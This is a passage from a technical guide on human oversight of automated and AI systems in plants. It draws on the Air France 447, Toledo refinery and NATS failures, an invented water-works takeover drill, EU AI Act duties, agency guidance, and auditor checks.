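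Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Lists of human strengths often include graceful degradation, which means getting gradually worse instead of failing suddenly. She advised against copying this in machines because it makes their failures harder to notice.

In the earlier example, a level controller hides a tank's leak by opening the inlet valve. If the valve is normally 40% open and the controller opens it by another two percentage points a minute, it is fully open after 30 minutes. An alarm set at 60% open would sound after 10 minutes, giving the operator 20 minutes' warning. The controller should keep holding the level after the alarm, because the alarm can reveal the failure without the controller suddenly stopping. The operator is then much better off than if they suddenly had to deal with both the leak and the valve.

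### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge. BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the accident from the flight recorders and published its final report in 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

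| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up, and the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying selects full thrust but keeps pulling the nose up |
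| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| About 2 minutes | The aircraft is falling, with its wings at about 40 degrees to the airflow |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

Nobody survived. Within the first minute, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally, so the crew had much less than the full four minutes to prevent the stall.

The autopilot failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, and the crew noticed at once. But no message identified the loss of reliable airspeed. The central display listed its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thought this could lead a crew to think the main danger was flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, adding to the confusion.

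Some of the remaining automation also misled the crew. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and later came back with nose-up commands. BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow them. The stall warning stopped when the airspeed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

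In a process plant, the software should withdraw any recommendation that depends on a failed sensor. If an alarm's sensor goes out of range, the alarm should stay on until another reading shows that the danger has passed.

The captain had under three minutes to understand events he hadn't seen. BEA wrote that he would have needed to question the co-pilots, but that the urgency of the situation prevented it. Calling a more experienced person is therefore a weak plan for a fast failure, unless that person has been following the process.

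Both co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise included none of the messages they now faced. Other crews had also struggled to diagnose similar failures. BEA found that crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had not applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Yet none of those flights crashed. Keeping the aircraft steady for the first minute probably mattered more than diagnosing the fault quickly.

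### The Toledo alarm flood

Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had much longer on 20 September 2022 and still did not find the cause in time. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes the accident.

A leak that morning had shut down one unit, and a crude-oil distillation tower had been unstable for much of the day. The night shift started at about 4:50 p.m. and changed the tower's feed at 4:56, which caused another upset. A drum connected to the tower began to fill with naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. At 5:41 a control-room operator opened a valve to send the excess to a second unit. That unit was bypassed, so the naphtha filled a tower there and overflowed into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies gas to the refinery's furnaces.

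The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The control room radioed the operators outside about seven minutes later, and in that time the console received 55 alarms. The outside operators began to drain the drum, and two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, eventually released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46, and the fire killed both brothers. At 7:04 a control-room operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve, 83 minutes after it had been opened.

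Industry guidance generally treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, because one operator can't respond to them all effectively. This console received 3,712 in twelve hours, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. The mix drum's alarm had a high priority and its own colour, but this helped little among so many others. An operator had also temporarily silenced the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower, which could have pointed to the source.

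Other evidence was misleading. The liquid that had entered the mix drum before was usually a non-flammable water mixture, and operators often drained vessels by hand. When they opened a valve at one of the drum's level instruments, the reading dropped to zero, as if the drum were emptying. A procedure for a high level in this drum might have instructed them to find the source first, but the refinery had none.

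The CSB concluded that the operators could have prevented or lessened the disaster if they had recognised the source during the alarm flood and closed the valve. Fewer alarms would have given them a better chance, but they would still have had a misleading level reading and no procedure to follow.

Monthly averages can hide this risk. The usual target is for a console to be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about seven hours of flooding a month, which could all fall in one shift. According to the CSB, the refinery now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly and reviews each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

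The refinery also changed the drum so that a valve now drains it automatically into a closed system when the level reaches 5%. The first response therefore no longer depends on a diagnosis. A new alarm compares two level instruments, one of which reads correctly only for the water mixture. If they differ by more than 10%, the liquid is probably a hydrocarbon such as naphtha. The alarm therefore helps operators understand what is in the drum as well as notice a problem.

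### A fallback that was too slow

When automation fails, some plants rely on people to do its work by hand until engineers repair it. This keeps the service running only if those people can do enough of the work. Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, reached the limit of its manual fallback on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, when its automatic flight-plan processing stopped.

The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, traces the failure to a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included a point in North Dakota with the code DVL, which Deauville in France also uses. The software confused the two and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received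 the same flight plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

The automatic system typically processed 800 flight plans an hour in busy periods, and about 900 at its peak. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. The system held four hours of flight data, but this went out of date as flights changed. Staff could keep up with the changes for only about two hours, so the company limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and eventually to 30 an hour.

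The fallback protected safety but did not prevent disruption. NATS found no flight safety events caused by the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the independent review put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The company estimated that reaching 80% of the automatic rate by hand would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, and that they would make more errors. The review accepted that hiring them was not justified.

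A faster repair looks more promising. According to NATS's timeline, processing stopped at 08:32, and engineers phoned the on-call specialist at home at 09:06. At 10:12 they agreed that he should come in, and he arrived at 11:47. They did not contact the software's supplier until 12:39. Within 20 minutes, the supplier told them how to isolate the flight plan, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

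The repair took 1 hour 48 minutes from the call to the supplier. If the engineers had called at 09:06 and the repair had taken as long, it would have finished at 10:54, just before the restrictions began. This estimate is optimistic, because their own work had ruled out several causes by the time they called at 12:39. They had followed a procedure that moved through one level of expertise after another. NATS now recommends guidance on when to call the supplier, including possible time limits. A plant could likewise require operators to call the next expert after a fixed time, even if they still have ideas to try.

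### Thirty-three minutes at the water works

At the invented water works, correcting a dosing error took 14 minutes, assuming the software was working and the operator could send the correction from the control room. Suppose the works has since moved dosing corrections to operation by exception. One night the software sets its chlorine target too low, and nobody vetoes the change. The underdosed water will reach the first houses in 30 minutes unless somebody closes the outlet valve. The automatic stop on the dosing pump doesn't help, because it protects only against too much chlorine.

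The usual alarm does not sound, because it compares the chlorine reading with the software's target and both are now too low. A second alarm, with a fixed limit, sounds after 8 minutes. The operator then needs 15 minutes to work out that the fault is in the software, not the analyser, and to decide to close the outlet. Walking to the valve and closing it by hand takes another 10 minutes.

8 + 15 + 10 = 33 minutes

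The valve closes three minutes too late, even though nobody has been slow. The works could fit an earlier alarm, an automatic hold or a larger tank. The best way to compare these options is by how much time each leaves for understanding and deciding, since that is the least predictable part of the response time.

| Change | Time left to understand and decide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 − 8 − 10 = 12 minutes | Less than the 15 needed |
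| Alarm at 2 minutes | 30 − 2 − 10 = 18 minutes | More false alarms |
| Larger tank that delays the water by 15 minutes | 45 − 8 − 10 = 27 minutes | Cost, and more bad water to discard after an error |
| Automatic hold | 120 − 30 = 90 minutes | Unnecessary holds use up stored water |

**An earlier alarm** could compare the dose with the water flow instead of with the software's target. This would cut the total to 27 minutes, but an operator who took 20 minutes to understand the fault would still be too late. Even an instant alarm would leave only 20 minutes to understand the fault and decide what to do.

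**A larger tank** between the dosing point and the outlet gives people more time without any new software. If the works treats 10 cubic metres a minute, adding 15 minutes of delay takes another 150 cubic metres of tank. To meet the chemical industry's rule that the operator should finish in half the time available, the works would need a 66-minute delay, which takes 360 cubic metres more than it has now. The tank also needs internal walls that lengthen the water's path, or some of the water will reach the outlet much sooner than average.

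**An automatic hold** closes the outlet with a motorised valve when the 8-minute alarm sounds. The valve takes 4 minutes to close, so the underdosed water stops flowing at 12 minutes, and the town then draws on the two hours of stored water. If the operator needs 30 minutes to restore the dose by hand and flush out the bad water, they have 90 minutes to understand the problem and decide what to do.

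The hold is the best of the three because it protects the town before anyone has diagnosed the fault. It should be fully autonomous and have its own controller and chlorine reading, so that the failed software can't disable it. The screen should show the reading that triggered the hold and how long the stored water will last, and it should no longer show the software's recommended dose.

But the hold depends on the store being full. If heavy demand has left only 40 minutes of water, the operator has 10 minutes to understand the fault, less than without the hold. The works should therefore treat a low store as a barrier out of service and require consent for dosing changes until the store refills. The earlier alarm is also worth fitting, because it is cheap and could trigger the hold sooner.

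### An unannounced drill

The 15 minutes allowed for understanding is a guess until the works measures it. Drills that begin with a card describing an alarm don't measure how long operators take to notice a problem, so the works could instead give operators two-hour simulator sessions of ordinary running while colleagues look after the real plant. Half the sessions would contain a fault at a random time, and the rest none. Operators will probably still respond faster in these sessions than they would on a quiet night at the plant.

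The first drill should reproduce the low chlorine target on its own. Later drills can add more than ten other alarms in ten minutes, as at Toledo, or a frozen reading that makes the dose look normal. The symptoms should differ from those in the last training session. Trainers should add one complication at a time so they can tell what caused a delay.

The trainer records when the operators first notice a problem, when they correctly name its cause, when they choose an action, and when the dose is back to normal. Crews of two usually talk as they work, so the trainer can often hear when they understand the fault and doesn't have to ask, which could give them a hint.

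Participants should be the staff on the roster, including those who work nights and holidays, rather than a team picked for the occasion. They should include whoever would go out to work the equipment by hand. The works should also test its call-out arrangements by phoning the on-call engineer without warning on a public holiday and timing the arrival. In the flight-planning failure, the specialist took 95 minutes to reach the site after agreeing to come in, which would use up most of the water works' two hours.

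A crew fails the drill if it doesn't restore the dose before the stored water runs out. After a failure, dosing corrections on that crew's shifts should again require an operator's consent until the crew passes a repeat drill. The automatic hold should stay fully autonomous, because the town needs it most when the operators are slow.

The works also needs a rule for lowering the level of automation on every shift. Suppose five crews each do two drills a year that include a fault, and the safety analysis assumes that operators fail one takeover in ten. If that assumption is right, at least one takeover will fail in about 65% of years, but three or more will fail in only about 7%. Three failures in ten would therefore be a good reason to require consent on every shift. Ten passes would be much weaker evidence in the other direction, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%,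 with 95% confidence.

The recorded times can reveal a problem before any crew fails. If crews regularly take 80 of the 90 minutes to understand the fault and decide what to do, the handover has almost no margin, even if they all pass. The times also show what to fix before raising the level of automation again. Crews that are slow to notice the fault need a better alarm, and those that are slow to understand it need a clearer screen or more practice in diagnosis. If they are slow to decide, they need a clearer procedure, and if they are slow to act, they need controls that are easier to reach.

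## Checking the arrangement against law and official guidance

Drills show whether the water works' crews can take over, but an inspector will also ask whether the arrangement is lawful and follows official advice. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for AI in critical infrastructure don't apply yet. The main guidance from the US and its allies on AI in plants is voluntary. Neither the Act nor that guidance bans fully autonomous operation.

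### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants aren't on the list, but AI in one can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

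The definition of a safety component changed in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for efficiency, convenience or similar purposes doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the failure test can catch systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

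At the invented water works, the dosing software would probably qualify as a safety component, because a wrong dose can make people ill. *Recital 55* of the Act leaves some doubt, because it describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and the dosing software mainly runs the process. The pump scheduler probably falls outside the definition if independent equipment protects the tank against both high and low levels. Without that equipment, a scheduling error could leave the town without water, and the failure test might apply.

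The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's own reading. They came out in May, before the new definition became law, so the final version may differ. The guidelines won't be binding, and their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

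The draft adds a condition that could exclude many small utilities. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI is high-risk under this heading only if the government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. Two water works could therefore run the same dosing software with the same chlorine and only one would have high-risk duties, so falling outside the Act is not evidence that a works' software is safe.

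### Advice can be high-risk too

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a plant generally can't avoid these duties by keeping its AI advisory, because they depend on the system's intended purpose, which adding a person doesn't change. A developer can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not just by requiring human involvement. The draft also treats several AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so splitting a task between them doesn't avoid the duties either.

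The draft's own examples are less consistent. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page counts AI that detects anomalies on an electricity grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but excludes it if it detects anomalies for an operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A control-room tool could easily fit both descriptions.

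Another excluded example is a tool that warns grid operators of likely outages. The Commission reasons that a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. But an operator who believes the warning may switch load onto the wrong line, and one who relies on the tool may miss an outage it fails to predict. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, many people followed a wrong diagnosis even when the aid could only advise. Until the Commission finalizes the examples, a company with such a tool would be safer treating it as high-risk.

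### Oversight without approval

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy", a phrase that would make little sense if the Act banned autonomous operation. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

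- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

None of these requires a person to approve an action beforehand. The same article requires this only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Since the legislators required prior approval for biometrics but not for infrastructure, the natural reading is that a water works may use any of the four levels.

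The Act's preamble also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the AI can't override (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*). The local controller that checks the pump scheduler's commands is one such constraint.

Two of the abilities need care in a plant. Stopping the AI is safe only if something else then does its job, so a stop button on an AI chlorine-leak detector should also close the valve or hand over to a conventional detector. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment showed that awareness of automation bias does little by itself, so a plant could meet the wording of Article 14 with a training slide and still have operators who approve wrong proposals.

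### The deployer's duties

The Act separates the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. A works that builds dosing software for its own use is both. Under Article 26, a deployer of high-risk AI must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
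- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the automatic logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

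Authority may be the hardest of these to show. An operator who can stop the dosing software but has to justify every stop to an annoyed manager has less authority than the job description suggests. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, because a plant that deleted them after that could not compare one winter with the next.

Article 26 doesn't specify how often operators must practise or how quickly they must take over. A separate "AI literacy" duty already applies to most workplace AI. It originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among staff. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a company could meet this duty even if a crew failed every takeover drill.

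### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| High-risk AI listed in Annex III, including water and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
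| Older high-risk AI intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk AI already in use or on the market when the rules start | Only after a significant change in its design |

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date, only one standard for high-risk AI had come out by October 2026, on quality management.

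The European Parliament and Council apply the exception for older AI to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a supplier sells its first dosing system in November 2027, a private water works could install an identical one in 2031 without any of the high-risk duties applying. It is unclear whether retraining the model would count as a significant change in design, but for safety purposes the works should treat retraining as one, as it should any other new model version.

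### The agencies' advice of December 2025

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, co-written with the US National Security Agency and others, is available now and is more specific about plants. It is entirely voluntary, although a contract or a regulator could make parts of it mandatory.

The agencies first ask operators to consider whether established technology would do the job. If operators still choose AI, the agencies advise them to limit how much it actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They also advise setting thresholds for switching to a non-AI fallback, which can be manual operation or traditional automation, but give no figures for these thresholds.

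They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills needed when it fails. They suggest training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or what they can see and hear. They also list keeping staff trained as a benefit of human-in-the-loop decisions, but that depends on what the person does. An operator who approves a prepared dose gets little practice at working one out, so approvals shouldn't count as practice in the crew's training plan.

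The agencies also want operators to know how an AI system's false alarms compare with the number of real events. Suppose leak-detection software checks a pipe every five minutes and wrongly reports a leak in one check out of 1,000. It will raise about 105 false alarms a year. If the pipe leaks twice a year and the software catches both leaks, 98% of its alarms are false. The supplier could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, but operators would still learn to dismiss the alarms.

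The warning that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions may also apply to models that only advise an operator. One reason given for it is that a model can invent a plausible answer and so give false information to the person deciding. That danger remains when an operator makes the final decision. A plant that uses a language model to suggest diagnoses during an emergency therefore can't answer the warning just by requiring an operator's approval.

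Their advice on contracts is easy to test. They say a plant should be able to switch AI features on and off itself, and its supplier should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. An auditor can check the first by asking to see a feature switched off at a quiet time.

### Actions too fast for a person

The advice to keep a human in the loop seems to conflict with how plants already work, because requiring approval before a grid relay operates or a reactor trips would remove the protection.

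For conventional equipment, the conflict mostly disappears because the documents mostly don't cover it. The AI Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. A float switch or an ordinary relay is therefore outside it. The CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but it also classes some conventional safety systems as AI and states that the advice may be applied to logic-based automation. An inspector who took that literally could ask for human approval of an emergency shutdown, which the agencies surely didn't intend.

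The agencies justify their advice partly by the delays AI can introduce. This is a weak argument for a human in the loop, because waiting for approval makes a slow system slower. If an AI model can't respond in time, the plant needs faster conventional automation. The better argument is that AI can make a problem worse before operators notice, which a person in the loop can help prevent if there is time.

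The hard case is a learned system that has to act within seconds. Suppose a grid company wants AI to connect shunt reactors when voltage rises as fast as it did in Spain in 2025. Operators couldn't approve each connection in time, but the agencies' advice leaves room for people to step in at other points, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or the system changes state. The company could arrange it this way:

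1. An operator arms the system at the start of a shift.
2. The system connects a reactor only if a separate voltage measurement agrees.
3. After three connections it needs a person's approval for more.
4. A conventional relay with a fixed voltage limit connects reactors if the AI does nothing, and the AI can't block it.

The first three connections are fully autonomous, and people decide when to allow them and whether to go further. This seems consistent with both Article 14 and the agencies' guidance to "limit" such control. With the third step, the fourth connection may come too late if nobody answers, so the relay has to be able to handle the rest alone. If tests show that the relay would do nearly as well without the AI, the company should leave the AI out.

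For reactors, the binding rules in Part 53 avoid the problem by asking instead whether safety relies on a person.

### NIST and ISO on taking back control

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. It recommends that organisations define and document human oversight, assess whether operators are proficient, and be able to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt the framework to that setting. The note only outlines what the profile should contain, so an auditor can't yet test a plant against the profile.

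ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, deals more directly with takeover. ISO calls an AI system controllable if a human "or another external agent" can intervene in its functioning. That agent could be a conventional safety system, which suits functions too fast for people. The specification covers whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes between parties, what resources the transfer requires, and what happens if the state is uncertain during it.

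At the water works, the main drawback of transferring control to a person is the time it takes. The dosing software was controllable in that a person could override it, but closing the outlet by hand took three minutes too long. An auditor should therefore ask for the measured time of a transfer as well as proof that one is possible.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can start by choosing one function and asking the night-shift operator what happens if nobody answers the system's next request. If the answer differs from the system's settings, the written procedure doesn't describe how the plant runs.

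The auditor next examines a random sample of decisions. If 5% of approvals were not properly checked, a sample of 60 gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The log has to contain enough to recognise such an approval, such as how long each one took. A sample of 60 is too small to show whether rare failures occur, so the auditor also needs the results of drills and barrier tests.

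The last two rows of the table apply at every level.

| Level or task | Claim | Record that would support it | Sign that oversight exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Operators judge the advice before acting | Readings opened, actions taken and reasons given, plus simulator results with wrong advice | Operators follow most of the wrong advice, or every logged reason is the same |
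| Consent-required | A person checks each action before it runs | Approval times beside the measured time for a proper check, and the number of requests per hour | Approvals take seconds, or come just as fast during an alarm flood |
| By exception | A person can check and veto in time | Countdown length beside the measured checking time, with all vetoes and unanswered countdowns | The countdown is shorter than the check, or reviewers find wrong actions that nobody vetoed |
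| Fully autonomous | Limits and a separate safety system contain mistakes | Barrier tests, and an investigation of each time a barrier acted | Staff widened a limit to stop alarms, or nobody has ever tested the stop button |
| Takeover | Every shift can do the job or reach a safe state without the automation | Times from unannounced drills, including nights and holidays | The plant has only attendance certificates, or the same team does every drill |
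| Lowering a level | Managers withdraw permission when the evidence no longer applies | Dated trigger events, the level before and after, and the tests that restored it | A new model version went live with no new tests and no change of level |
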